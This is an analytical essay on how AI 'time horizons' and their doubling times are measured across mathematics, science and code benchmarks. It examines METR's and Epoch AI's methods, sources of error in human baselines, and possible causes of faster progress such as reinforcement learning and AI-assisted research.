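When a benchmark publishes only overall scores, the doubling time is proportional to the slope that researchers assume. Suppose all the questions take a person equally long, and over an interval Δt the logarithm of the best model's odds of success rises by L. The horizon has then doubled L/β times, so the doubling time is

T = β · Δt / L

This is why doubling the slope in the invented four-choice test, from 0.6 to 1.2, makes the doubling time twice as long, 10.4 months instead of 5.2.

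The horizons also change with the assumed slope. A model that solves 80% of 20-minute problems has a horizon of 99 minutes at a slope of 0.6 and 45 minutes at a slope of 1.2. A model that solves 20% of them has a horizon of 4 minutes at the lower slope and 9 minutes at the higher one. An assumed slope that is too low therefore makes the horizons of weak models too short and those of strong models too long, so the trend between them looks too steep.

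This matters much less when the tasks vary widely in length, because the score then depends mainly on how many tasks are shorter than the model's horizon. METR tested this on its own suite by estimating horizons from only the models' overall success rates and an assumed slope of 0.6. The estimates were usually within 25% of the original horizons and always within a factor of two. This was a favourable test, since 0.6 is the average slope on that suite. GPQA Diamond's questions are similar in length, so the problem is greater there.

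### METR's checks on its approximate method

METR also compared detailed and approximate methods on AIME, GPQA and LiveCodeBench. For AIME and GPQA, the detailed method used Epoch AI's results for individual questions, while the approximate method used overall scores for similar benchmarks that METR found online. For LiveCodeBench, the approximate method ignored the separate scores for easy, medium and hard problems. The approximate method produced faster growth estimates in all three cases.

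METR thinks growth on AIME probably looks fast because data is missing for models from early 2024. Time horizons on software tasks barely grew between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. If the same was true in mathematics, leaving out the end of that period would make average growth look faster.

The assumed slope of 0.6 was far too low for LiveCodeBench. METR calculated that the benchmark would have the same slope as METR's own suite only if hard problems took people about 40 times as long as easy ones, but it had assumed they took five times as long. Forty times as long is 5.3 doublings and five times is 2.3, so the LiveCodeBench slope is about 5.3/2.3 times 0.6, or roughly 1.4. Because the approximate method used 0.6, it converted the high scores of o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, into a much longer horizon than the detailed scores supported.

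METR attributes the difference on GPQA to strong models having lower slopes, which the approximate method ignores. This is puzzling, because a lower slope should lengthen a strong model's horizon and make the detailed trend steeper than the approximate one. In the invented example, a slope of 0.3 would raise the later model's horizon from 149 minutes to more than 12 hours. A possible answer is that METR dropped individual models with slopes below 0.25, which would tend to have the longest horizons.

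METR's main results for these three benchmarks use the detailed data, so they avoid the errors in this comparison. METR had no results for individual problems on MATH, so a wrong slope there could go unnoticed.

### Where the human times came from

The slope is only as good as the human times behind it, and METR's sources for these were uneven:

| Benchmark | Source of the human times |
|---|---|
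| METR's software suite | Timed professionals for most tasks, estimates for the rest |
| SWE-bench Verified | Annotators' estimates for an engineer who knows the code |
| GPQA Diamond | The average of two experts' times on each question |
| LiveCodeBench | One researcher's rule of thumb: 8, 20 and 40 minutes for easy, medium and hard problems |
| MATH | One researcher's own times |
| Mock AIME | An assumption based on the length of the exam |

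METR's Thomas Kwa timed himself on MATH questions with a simple app he built until he had four examples at each of five difficulty levels. He answered 24 of 28 questions correctly, without a calculator. With so few examples, one that takes four times as long as it should raises the geometric mean for its level by 41%.

The LiveCodeBench times come from one author's memory of practising for job interviews. METR is not particularly confident in them, and warns that the newest version of the benchmark may contain more problems from Codeforces, a contest site with much harder problems. If hard problems took 40 times as long as easy ones, a horizon that grew from the easy level to the hard level would have doubled 5.3 times instead of 2.3, so the same scores over the same months would give a doubling time less than half as long.

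The time estimates for AIME questions affect the comparison between fields the most. Kwa, who took the exam four times at school, assumed that a contestant divides the three hours among the 15 questions and spends five times as long on the longest as on the shortest. This gives just under 5 minutes for the first question and about 24 minutes for the last.

He then divided each time by the chance that a contestant who scores about 10 out of 15 would solve the question. He put that chance at 98% for the first question and 10% for the last. The first question stays at about 5 minutes, but the last one rises to four hours. The range of lengths widens from a factor of 5 to a factor of 49, or from 2.3 doublings to 5.6.

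METR's doubling time of about three months on Mock AIME depends heavily on this adjustment for human failures. With unadjusted times, the doubling time would have been roughly seven months if models had taken the same number of months to move from the easiest questions to the hardest. METR didn't make this adjustment for its own suite, which may be part of why progress looks faster in contest mathematics than in software.

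The adjustment also depends on whose failures Kwa counts. Times for a contestant who nearly always solves the last question would need almost no adjustment. Kwa notes that the tasks would be shorter if he had measured them against top AIME scorers. He says he chose a weaker contestant to be roughly consistent with the people who set the times for MATH and for METR's suite.

### Errors that cancel and errors that do not

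Baseline groups differ in skill on every benchmark, but this does not always affect the doubling time. Naam points out that METR's times are for generally skilled programmers, and that an expert in the relevant field might be up to ten times faster. If experts were ten times faster on tasks of every length, horizons based on their times would be a tenth as long, but the doubling time would stay the same. Models would be forecast to reach a given horizon 3.3 doublings later, or about 13 months at four months per doubling.

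The doubling time changes when the error grows or shrinks with the length of the task. Suppose the measured time t′ is related to the true time t by

t′ = k · t^g

Here k is a constant factor and g describes how the error changes with length. The measured horizon h′ and the true horizon h follow the same rule, h′ = k · h^g. Dividing a later horizon by an earlier one removes k but leaves g, so the measured number of doublings is g times the true number, and the measured doubling time is the true one divided by g. When g is 1, the error is the same proportion at every length and doesn't affect the trend.

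The size of the effect depends on the range of task lengths. Suppose the human times are correct for the shortest tasks and three times too long for the longest. If the true lengths run from 4 minutes to 4 hours (5.9 doublings), the measured range is 7.5 doublings, and a true doubling time of four months appears to be 3.2 months. If the true lengths run only from 8 to 40 minutes, the same error reduces the measured doubling time to 2.4 months. This kind of error therefore affects METR's suite, with tasks from one second to about 30 hours, much less than LiveCodeBench or AIME.

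The doubling time on METR's suite changed by less than 10% when ErnestScribbler varied the treatment of human task times. METR's trend treats these times as exact, whereas the reanalysis allowed for failed human attempts, tasks with few attempts and tasks that no human completed.

The horizons were less stable. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would make each horizon 2.3 times longer or shorter, equivalent to about five months of progress at four months per doubling. Counting failed human attempts lengthened the horizons by 28 to 47%. Even if the smallest increase applied to the oldest model and the largest to the newest, the trend would gain only a fifth of a doubling. On AIME, by contrast, adjusting for failures more than doubled the number of doublings.

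ErnestScribbler did not have the data to test for one possible bias. If METR gave harder tasks to stronger people, the long tasks would look too short relative to the easy ones. That would make g less than 1 and the measured doubling time too long, so software horizons would be growing faster than METR reports. The result is also worth checking independently with the public code, because ErnestScribbler is a pseudonymous blogger who relied on AI for practically all of that code.

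In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin objects more broadly to the baselines, arguing that METR's results rest on a very small and biased sample of its own peers. A commenter on the AI news site Transformer argues that annotators guessed many of the human times in the nine-benchmark comparison, and that the benchmarks therefore share sources of error, which makes their agreement weak evidence that the trend is robust.

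The objection weakens the claim that every field is growing at a similar rate, because a bias shared by all the benchmarks could produce that similarity. A shared bias is a weaker explanation for differences between fields. If annotators misjudged long tasks in the same way on every benchmark, all the doubling times would be wrong by the same factor and their order would not change. A false gap would have to come from an error specific to one benchmark, such as the way failures on AIME are treated.

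### Periods, models and tasks

In METR's software series, the doubling time since 2019 is 2.2 times the doubling time since 2024. The choice of period can therefore create a gap as wide as most of the gaps between fields, even though each model's horizon stays the same.

METR's 2025 comparison measured growth over different periods for different benchmarks, because the best models' horizons reached the measured range of task lengths sooner on some benchmarks than on others. Two fields could therefore have had identical growth rates on every date and still have different doubling times, if that rate changed over time.

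Counting only record-setting models also favors measurements that are too high by chance, since those that are too low usually drop out of the trend. The uncertainty is largest for the strongest recent models, so chance may have inflated their horizons most, which would make growth look too fast. If chance inflated all the records by the same factor, the doubling time would be unaffected.

Differences in set-up can have a similar effect. METR gave models enough computing time on its own suite for their performance to level off, and Epoch AI used a standard procedure for GPQA Diamond, Mock AIME and SWE-bench Verified. Many other leaderboards mix results from different scaffolds. If later entries use better scaffolds, some of the improvement in their horizons comes from the scaffolds rather than the models.

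Changing the tasks affects both the measured time horizons and their estimated growth rate. The estimated doubling time since 2023 is a fifth shorter with the January 2026 edition of METR's suite than with the old one, although most of the tasks are the same and both editions cover the same kind of work. METR's 95% confidence intervals, 129 to 211 days for the old edition and 107 to 161 for the new one, overlap widely. A gap of a fifth between the doubling times for mathematics and code is therefore weak evidence that the two fields differ.

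A steady doubling time is an assumption. In *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, the statistician Jonas Moss fitted four growth curves to the January data. The curves fit the data about equally well but gave very different forecasts.

### The strongest models

Errors that affect only the strongest models change the end of a trend and therefore its doubling time. In March 2026, METR corrected an error in its fitting procedure. The procedure had penalized steep slopes, a common way to keep estimates stable, and this made every curve slightly too flat. According to METR, the error tended to shorten the horizons of weak models and lengthen those of strong models.

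The largest reduction, 20%, is about a third of a doubling. Subtracting that from the six doublings between GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.5 would lengthen the doubling time from 93 days to about 98, so the mistake had only a small effect on the growth rate.

Other reasonable choices make a bigger difference. The logistic curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, but models occasionally fail tasks that should be trivial. These failures flatten the fitted curve. Because the suite has no tasks longer than 30 hours to constrain the other end, the flatter curve crosses 50% at a longer task length, which increases the estimated horizon.

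When METR changed all of Claude Opus 4.6's failures on tasks under 15 minutes to successes, the model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though its record was now strictly better.

METR also repeated the analysis without the tasks whose instructions and solutions are public, about 15% of the suite. Most models' horizons changed by 5 to 10%, but Claude Opus 4.6's fell by 40%, almost entirely because of its high scores on the machine-learning problems from RE-Bench. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and simple checks found no sign that the model had memorised the RE-Bench problems. METR suspects that the drop just shows how much a few tasks can affect a model's horizon.

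Random errors in the human times also affect the strongest models most. METR estimates that 80% of individual human attempts fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and 80% of researchers' estimates within a factor of four. The longest recorded times are likely to be overestimates, which makes the horizons of models that solve those tasks too long.

To estimate the size of this effect, METR added more random error to the times, measured how the horizons changed and extrapolated back to zero error. This reduced Claude Opus 4.6's horizon by 25 to 40%, depending on the tasks included, but had no substantial effect on models before Claude Opus 4.5. The extrapolation is very uncertain, and METR could not rule out any reduction between 0 and 60%.

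The table shows how these changes would affect the growth rate between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with its horizon held at one hour, and Claude Opus 4.6, released a little over 11 months later. A trend line through all the models would change less because it depends less on the last one.

| Analysis | Horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| METR's published fit | 12 hours | 97 days |
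| No failures on tasks under 15 minutes | 9 hours | 109 days |
| Adjusted for errors in human times | 7.6 hours | 118 days |
| Private tasks only | 7.2 hours | 122 days |
| Private tasks only, adjusted for errors in human times | 5.3 hours | 143 days |

Capping task lengths gave a smaller reduction. When METR treated every task longer than eight hours as an eight-hour task, recent horizons fell by 10 to 15%. Extreme overestimates of how long the longest tasks take are therefore unlikely to explain the long horizons by themselves.

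### The choice of success rate

The 80% horizon is not a fully independent check on the trend. Both horizons come from the same logistic curve, which has only two parameters, so results on hard tasks affect both. METR notes that a model's 80% horizon can get shorter when the model improves on tasks it solves 20% of the time. If all models had the same slope, the 80% horizon would be a fixed fraction of the 50% horizon, and the two would have the same doubling time. When METR tested different curves on tasks left out of the fit, a single shared slope gave the best predictions.

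A different definition of success can change the growth rate far more. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* uses METR's data to find the longest tasks on which a model is still more reliable than the people in the baseline group. The length of these tasks doubles every 1.9 months, compared with 6.8 months for the 50% horizon over the same period.

People also fail more often on longer tasks, so the human curve slopes downwards too. If the model's slope is β and the human slope is b, each doubling of the 50% horizon moves the point where the curves cross by β/(β − b) doublings. If the human slope were 72% as steep as the model's, a 50% horizon that doubled every 6.8 months would give a crossing point that doubled every 1.9 months.

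The crossing point becomes unstable when the two slopes are nearly equal. *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* suggests this with the figure in its title, which is more than 800,000 years, and concedes that the horizons are quite sensitive to the human baseline. Part of the extra speed comes from failures by METR's human participants, some of whom lacked the relevant expertise, so the 1.9-month figure cannot be compared with those for mathematics or science.

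### Doublings that come cheaply

Even if human times were measured perfectly, some doublings would take less improvement than others. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* found that METR's software tasks hardly get more difficult as their length increases from about 2 to 30 minutes. GPT-4o's horizon was 5 minutes, so 2.6 of the six doublings between it and Claude Opus 4.5 fell within that range. A fast doubling time for 2024 may partly reflect horizons being in that range at the time.

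The study's flexible difficulty curve, shared by all the models, predicted results on held-out tasks better than METR's approach on all 12 measures of accuracy. Most of the improvement came from models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, largely from the GPT-4 era. Some of these models' horizons moved outside METR's original confidence intervals, while those of the strongest models hardly changed. This makes the start of any trend that begins in 2023 or early 2024 less certain than it looks.

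The overall growth trend is more reliable than these individual horizons. The study also estimates each model's ability directly, with a method like item response theory. After rescaling, these estimates almost exactly match METR's published horizons (R² = 0.996). METR's trend may therefore describe steady growth in ability even where its values in minutes are misleading.

The flat stretch also complicates comparisons between fields. By METR's estimate, LiveCodeBench problems take 8 to 40 minutes, which is mostly within that stretch, but on LiveCodeBench difficulty rises steeply over this range. Going from an 8-minute horizon to a 30-minute one would therefore take much more improvement on LiveCodeBench than on METR's software tasks. This means that comparing two benchmarks' doubling times doesn't establish whether models are improving at the same rate on both.

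### Which gaps remain

These errors make any ranking of mathematics, science and code by doubling time unreliable. The doubling times of three months on Mock AIME and four months on METR's software suite are too close to rank, because adjusting for human failures could more than double the AIME figure. GPQA Diamond cannot be ranked against either, because question length stopped predicting failure as models improved. The doubling times on SWE-bench Verified and METR's own tasks differ by a factor of two, as large as most of the gaps between fields, even though both benchmarks consist largely of software work.

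The strongest evidence for a real difference comes from Project Euler. Its doubling time is 75 days, or about 90 without the weakest model, compared with 97 days for software. METR's possible corrections would lengthen the software figure to between 109 and 143 days, but nobody has applied the same corrections to Project Euler. The data suggest faster growth in computational mathematics, though a modest change in the human times could remove the difference.

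The horizons for these fields, at 50 to 200 minutes in early 2025, were also too close to rank. If each benchmark's estimate could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, two equal horizons could appear to differ by a factor of five. Errors of that size can't explain the gap for computer use, where horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for mathematics and code.

Measurement error is an equally poor explanation for the slow growth of Tesla's driving software. If software horizons really doubled only every 20 months, g would have to be 5 to produce a measured doubling time of four months. Each doubling in the true length of a programming task would then multiply its recorded human time by 32, and no error in METR's timings is close to that large.

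## Why some domains may really advance faster

When measurement error cannot explain a gap in doubling times, models may really be improving faster at one kind of work than at another. Both the way developers train models and the tasks themselves may contribute.

A cause explains a difference in doubling times only if its effect keeps growing. A one-off improvement in tools, for example, lengthens a domain's horizon and a fixed handicap shortens it, but neither changes how fast the horizon grows afterwards.

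### Training on answers a program can check

In reinforcement learning on checkable answers, a model attempts the same problem many times, a program checks each answer, and training makes the reasoning behind correct answers more likely. Mathematics and code suit this method because a program can compare a number with an answer key, or run a set of tests, in seconds. A person usually has to judge a legal brief or a research plan, which is slower and less consistent. Once developers used this training on a large scale, progress should therefore have sped up more in mathematics and code than in work that is hard to check.

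Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) looks for such a speed-up in four measures:

- the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score per model that combines many benchmarks
- the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon
- an index of mathematical ability
- an index based on WeirdML V2, a set of unusual machine-learning problems for which a model has to write working code

For the mathematics index, Epoch AI combined results on individual questions from the hardest level of MATH, Mock AIME, FrontierMath and MathArena. It used an item response model, in which the probability that a model answers a question correctly is

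p = σ(a(θ − b))

Here θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty and a is how sharply the question separates weak models from strong ones. Epoch AI fixed the scale by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet a score of 130 and GPT-5 a score of 150. The index can track progress onto harder benchmarks as easy ones saturate. It can show that growth sped up, but it has no doubling time because it is measured in points.

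Epoch AI then compared eight curves on each measure. They were a single straight line, which represents steady progress, a pair of lines with one for reasoning models and one for all others, a line that could bend once, and five curves that accelerated in different ways. A more flexible curve can usually fit past data better, so Epoch AI judged the curves by how well they predicted results for models not used to fit them. For METR's horizon, it fitted each curve to data up to January 2024 and measured the error in the curve's predictions of later results. It then added one data point at a time, refitting the curves and measuring the errors again, until the data ran out. The main criterion was the average error over the six months after each cut-off. Epoch AI also repeated the ranking with individual data points left out to see how stable it was.

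The pair of lines predicted best across the ECI, METR's horizon and the mathematics index. Reasoning models started above the older trend and then improved two to three times as fast. Because METR's measure is logarithmic, this means a doubling time a half to a third as long. Several of the accelerating curves predicted nearly as well, so the study is good evidence of a speed-up, but its size remains uncertain. The conclusion held when Epoch AI changed which models it counted and when it corrected for developers now releasing models more often.

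The ECI scores that Epoch AI published in a separate analysis show both the jump and the faster growth afterwards:

| Interval | Rise in the best ECI score | Rise per year |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 (March 2022) to Gemini 1.5 Pro (May 2024) | 13.7 points | 6 points |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro to o1 (December 2024) | 10.0 points | 18 points |
| o1 to Gemini 3 Pro (November 2025) | 11.7 points | 13 points |

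The early scores are uncertain by several points, so the yearly rates are rough. That analysis dates the acceleration to April 2024 for the ECI, with growth 90% faster afterwards, and to October 2024 for METR's horizon, with growth 40% faster. The first reasoning model came out between those dates, in September 2024. A sudden jump in September could make a fitted line bend too early, so the April date does not rule out reasoning models as the cause. But the estimated size of the acceleration depends heavily on the method, with 40% in one analysis and 100 to 200% in the other.

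On WeirdML V2, a single straight line gave the best predictions, so Epoch AI found no sign of acceleration. A model gets only five attempts to submit code and has no outside tools, and developers have not focused their recent training on such conditions. The data also cover only about a year before reasoning models, which may be too little to reveal a change.

If the lack of acceleration on WeirdML is real, it would count against the simplest version of the theory. WeirdML problems are programming problems with automatic scoring, so they are just as checkable as the tasks on which progress sped up. The result would suggest that models improve fastest on the kinds of task developers train them on, and that being easy to check only makes a task convenient to train on.

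The study does not test whether work that is hard to check improved more slowly, because the three measures that accelerated draw mostly on mathematics and programming. Science questions fall in between. A program can check a multiple-choice answer as easily as a sum, but the training can reward only answers that the model produces at least occasionally. If a model has never learned a fact about a rare enzyme, more attempts will mostly produce more guesses. This could help explain why o3-mini clearly beat o1 in mathematics and physics on Humanity's Last Exam but not in chemistry or biology, although those samples were small.

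### Whether the boost has faded

The speed-up from reinforcement learning may be temporary. A commenter on the AI Alignment Forum, popst, argues that developers are scaling up methods that cost much more to expand, and that growth looks fast only because it started from a very low level.

If a developer uses 1% of its training computation for reinforcement learning, raising that share to 50% allows 50 times as much of this training with the same total. After that, the share can at most double, and any further growth has to come from more total computation. Horizons in mathematics and code would remain longer than they would have been without the increase, but their doubling times would gradually return towards the older rate. For software, the doubling time would lengthen from about three months to six or seven.

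No such slowdown was visible by the autumn of 2026. Second-hand reports of METR's November edition give a doubling time of 3.6 months, though a figure averaged over several years could hide a recent slowdown. METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic provides more direct evidence. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR found that scores on Anthropic's own version of the ECI had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before.

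A larger model could also produce a temporary rise. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* considers this explanation for Claude Mythos Preview's high score. According to leaked information, the model belongs to a new tier of Anthropic models larger than the Opus line. If Anthropic used more computation than its usual trend, later models might improve more slowly as computation returned to that trend. The post's writer could not find reliable estimates of the computation used. METR, which saw internal data, was confident that faster growth in training computation did not cause Anthropic's acceleration.

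These results are evidence against a general slowdown by late 2026, but not against a declining contribution from reinforcement learning, because another cause could have made up for the decline. Mathematics would be a good place to look for such a decline, since little else about its benchmarks' tasks has changed. But the Project Euler series ends in March 2026, and FrontierMath Tier 4 is saturated.

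### More computation at answer time

A reasoning model can use more computation on a hard problem by writing out more steps before it answers. It can try one approach, find a contradiction and start over. The extra computation helps most when the model can work out the answer from what it already has, as in a proof or a program. It helps less when the model lacks a fact it needs, so mathematics and code should again gain more than recall questions.

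In Holmes and Schmitt's results on Project Euler, GPT-5.4's token use grew as human time to the power 0.64. If computation were the only limit, ten times as many tokens would let the model solve problems that take people about 37 times as long (10^(1/0.64)), or about five doublings of the horizon. The real gain is probably much smaller, because reliability appeared to limit the models more than computation did.

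Larger budgets have helped AI solve research problems in mathematics. GPT-6 Astra solved five Erdős conjectures, and three of the solutions cost more than the main test's $300 limit. That test does not measure how much the same increase in budget would help in biology or programming.

In the study by Ward, Gould and Woodruff, the horizons of models that answer without writing out any reasoning doubled roughly once a year. If the horizon with reasoning doubles every four months, or three times a year, written reasoning might account for about two of those three doublings. The comparison is rough because the tasks and conditions differ.

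Answer-time computation speeds up growth only while developers keep increasing it. A single tenfold increase would raise the horizon once, and three such increases would make each answer a thousand times as expensive unless the cost of computation fell. The effect on growth could therefore fade for much the same reason as that of reinforcement learning. The two effects are also hard to separate, because reinforcement learning is part of what makes a long chain of reasoning useful.

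### A falling error rate per step

If every step of a task carries the same risk of an irrecoverable mistake, q, independently of the others, the chance of completing n steps is

p = (1 − q)^n

If a model has the same chance q of making an error at each step, its chance of completing n steps without one falls to 50% when n is about 0.69/q. That number of steps is the model's horizon, so halving the error rate doubles the horizon. At an error rate of 1% the horizon is 69 steps, and at 0.5% it is 138. If each step takes a person a minute, the horizon goes from 1 hour 9 minutes to 2 hours 18 minutes.

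| Steps in the task | Success at 1% error per step | Success at 0.5% error per step |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 95% | 98% |
| 69 | 50% | 71% |
| 138 | 25% | 50% |
| 276 | 6% | 25% |

Raising single-step accuracy from 99% to 99.5% would barely change scores on a test of short questions, but it doubles or quadruples the success rate on long tasks. Recall questions gain almost nothing. If a model knows the necessary fact for 80% of questions and then needs three correct steps to use it, halving the error rate per step from 1% to 0.5% raises its score only from 78% to 79%.

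This mechanism explains why scores on long tasks can rise suddenly, and why a test of knowledge may have no meaningful horizon. It does not by itself explain why doubling times differ. If the error rate halves every four months in both mathematics and software, both horizons double every four months, even if one starts at ten minutes and the other at ten hours. The growth rates differ only if errors fall faster in one domain, which may depend on how developers train models.

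The philosopher Toby Ord had suggested a constant risk of failure as the default assumption for AI agents. In February 2026 he gave it up, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, after an analysis by Gus Hamilton. Hamilton fitted METR's data with the Weibull distribution, a standard model of how long things last before they fail:

p = exp(−(t/λ)^k)

Here t is the length of the task in human time, λ sets the scale, and k describes how the risk changes as the task goes on. The risk is constant when k is 1 and falls when k is below 1. Hamilton's estimates of k were below 1 for every model, mostly around 0.6, and changed little as models improved. Nearly all the progress came from changes in λ, which lower the risk by the same proportion at every point in the task. METR's logistic curve fits the data slightly better than the Weibull, though, so the exact shape is uncertain.

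When the risk of error falls over the course of a task, a given cut in that risk lengthens the horizon more than it would if the risk were constant. With k at 0.6, halving the risk throughout the task multiplies the horizon by 2^(1/0.6), or about 3.2, instead of 2. Cutting the risk by about a third is enough to double the horizon. If error rates fell equally fast in two domains, the one with the lower k would therefore have the shorter doubling time.

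This makes the lead of computational mathematics harder to explain. A roughly constant risk of failure fits the Project Euler results fairly well, so if the horizon there doubles every 75 days, the risk also halves about every 75 days. In software, where the horizon doubles every 97 days and k is 0.6, the risk halves only about every 162 days. On this reading, errors fell more than twice as fast in mathematics as in software, a wider gap than the one between the doubling times.

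The software figure is correct only if the risk of failure falls during each task. The same pattern could appear if the risk were constant within each task but differed between tasks, because the long tasks a model completed would mostly be those with an unusually low risk per hour. METR's results for GPT-5 suggest some variation of this kind, since the model always solved about a third of the tasks near its horizon and always failed on another third. If this variation explains the whole pattern, halving the risk on every task doubles the horizon, and software errors have halved every 97 days after all.

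### Weak perception and tools

Inaccurate clicks limit a model's success at computer use, even when its plan is good. If each click is 95% accurate, a task that needs 15 correct clicks succeeds at most 46% of the time. At 99% accuracy, that limit rises to 86%, and the number of clicks a model can make with a 50% chance of making no errors grows from about 13 to 69.

A domain with such a weakness should have short horizons until developers fix it, and unusually fast growth when they do. Computer use fits the first prediction, since its horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software in METR's 2025 comparison. It did not clearly fit the second, because its horizons grew at a similar rate to those in other domains. Perception and tools may have been improving at about the same pace as reasoning, which would keep the gap roughly constant. But METR's estimate for computer use ends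 in 2025, so it does not include any later catch-up.

### Slow or costly feedback

Trial and error is faster when each trial is quick and inexpensive. If a set of software tests takes a minute and a laboratory experiment takes a week, a single computer can run the tests about 10,000 times before the experiment gives one result. Adding computers to run more tests costs little, while running more experiments requires more equipment, materials and staff. Laboratory work should therefore improve more slowly, unless simulations can replace most of the experiments.

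Self-driving software also becomes harder to test as it improves, because failures become rarer. Measuring the failure rate to within about 10% requires observing roughly 100 failures. That takes 100 hours of driving if the software fails once an hour, and 10,000 hours if it fails once every 100 hours. Each time the horizon doubles, an equally precise test of the next version requires twice as much driving. A large fleet can collect those hours in parallel, but the amount of data it collects also has to double each time.

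The 20-month doubling time of Tesla's software is consistent with slow feedback, but that need not be the only cause, because the cars also depend on accurate perception and on a computer small enough to fit in the vehicle. We have no doubling time for laboratory work. GPT-6 Astra gained less in biology and chemistry than in computational research, but this may reflect better computer skills rather than slow feedback in the laboratory.

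### Where developers spend their money

Developers can pay specialists to write training problems, build simulated workplaces and collect examples of expert work. They have more reason to do this in fields whose customers pay well. Success then brings in more money for further training, so AI could keep improving faster for years in fields with strong demand.

Revenue has grown quickly enough to make this plausible. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* reports that the combined revenue of leading developers, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. OpenAI's revenue grew three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's about tenfold. However, these totals are not broken down by field. Developers can also spend the extra money on computation, which helps every kind of task. And revenue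 may rise because models have improved, so the connection does not show which came first.

Customer demand does not easily explain the progress in mathematics. Few businesses pay for solutions to contest problems, yet time horizons in mathematics seem to have grown at least as fast as those in software. Developers may value mathematics for other reasons, such as publicity or the hope that skills learned there carry over to other work. Epoch AI notes that developers have explicitly targeted both mathematics and programming, which are also the fields where answers are easiest to check.

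### Causes the data cannot tell apart

Demand and checkability therefore predict almost the same thing at present. Researchers could separate them with tasks that have only one of the two properties, such as newly invented puzzles, which are easy to check but have no customers, or legal drafting, which has many customers but no automatic check. Faster progress on the puzzles would support checkability as the explanation, provided developers did not start training on them once a benchmark appeared. WeirdML V2 is the closest existing example of a checkable task without customers. Its steady growth is slight evidence that developers' attention matters, but the shortage of early data weakens that evidence.

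Researchers also cannot use release dates to separate the effects of reinforcement learning from those of answer-time computation. Epoch AI calls its division into reasoning and other models imperfect because heavier reinforcement learning, larger answer-time budgets and written-out reasoning all arrived within a few months. A developer could separate the effects by training versions of one model with different amounts of reinforcement learning and testing each with several answer-time budgets on mathematics, science and code. Outside researchers can vary the budget of a finished model, but they usually cannot repeat its training.

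A falling error rate is not a rival to these explanations, since better training, longer reasoning and more accurate tools could all reduce errors.

### Causes that lift every domain together

Other causes, such as larger training runs, better general methods and the use of AI in AI research, should speed up most domains at once. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers merged eight times as many lines of code per person per day in the second quarter of 2026, though the company says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain.

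AI assistance probably did not cause the acceleration in 2024. popst argues that the acceleration began at least 18 months before models could help researchers much, and dates useful help to Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5-Codex. AI assistance is a more plausible cause of later progress.

METR investigated that period at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, using internal data and staff interviews. It estimates that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast in October 2026 as between March 2024 and October 2025. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR considered anything from 1.3 to 3 times plausible. The benchmark figure of 1.9 has a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

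METR attributes perhaps 80% of the acceleration to AI, with great uncertainty. If that share applies to the extra speed, Anthropic would have been working at twice its old rate with AI and about 1.2 times that rate without it. METR also thinks other causes played a large role in late 2025. Staff told METR that AI mainly assisted researchers rather than making fully independent contributions.

The estimate depends on which models are included. thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that the results from public models alone could be explained by one jump at Claude Mythos Preview and an otherwise unchanged growth rate, but he thinks the unreleased models make that explanation much harder to defend. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a report from a small news site, adds that the figure ranged from 1.1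 to 2.9 across analyses and fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' are.

Outsiders cannot check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said in a statement that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

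A cause that speeds up every domain equally leaves the ratio between doubling times unchanged, but it makes the horizons diverge faster. Suppose one horizon doubles every three months and another every six. In a year, the first grows 16-fold and the second 4-fold. If both doubling times halve, they grow 256-fold and 16-fold, so the ratio of the first horizon to the second grows 16-fold in a year instead of 4-fold.

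AI-assisted research may not help every domain equally. Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR warned the acceleration might be limited to well-specified tasks that a program or a language model can grade. If so, AI-assisted research would widen the gap in doubling times between those tasks and less clearly defined work.

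## Whether one general ability lies behind the curves

Some causes of progress improve performance in every domain, and others in only a few. The growth in mathematics, science and code could therefore come from one general ability, or from several separate abilities that developers happen to improve at the same time.

### What each hypothesis predicts

If one general ability determines success in all three domains, a model that beats another in mathematics should usually beat it in science and programming too. The domains may start at different levels, but their curves should rise together. If each domain depends on a separate ability, models should rank differently from one benchmark to the next, and the gaps between domains should widen or shrink depending on what developers work on.

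If time horizons for computer use are 50 times shorter than those for software and both double every four months, the ratio stays the same and computer use remains about 23 months behind.

Now suppose two domains both start with a one-hour horizon, but one doubles every three months and the other every six:

| Time | Faster domain | Slower domain | Gap | Lag of the slower domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
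| Start | 1 hour | 1 hour | None | None |
| 1 year | 16 hours | 4 hours | 4-fold | 6 months |
| 2 years | 256 hours | 16 hours | 16-fold | 12 months |
| 3 years | 4,096 hours | 64 hours | 64-fold | 18 months |

A widening gap does not quite rule out a single ability, because domains may respond to it by different amounts. Suppose the horizon h in each domain depends on a general ability C:

log₂ h = a + k · C

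Here a is the domain's starting level and k is how strongly its horizon responds to C. If k is twice as large in mathematics as in programming, the mathematics horizon doubles twice as fast, although the same ability drives both. But the ratio between the two rates must then stay constant, so if progress in programming speeds up by half, progress in mathematics must too.

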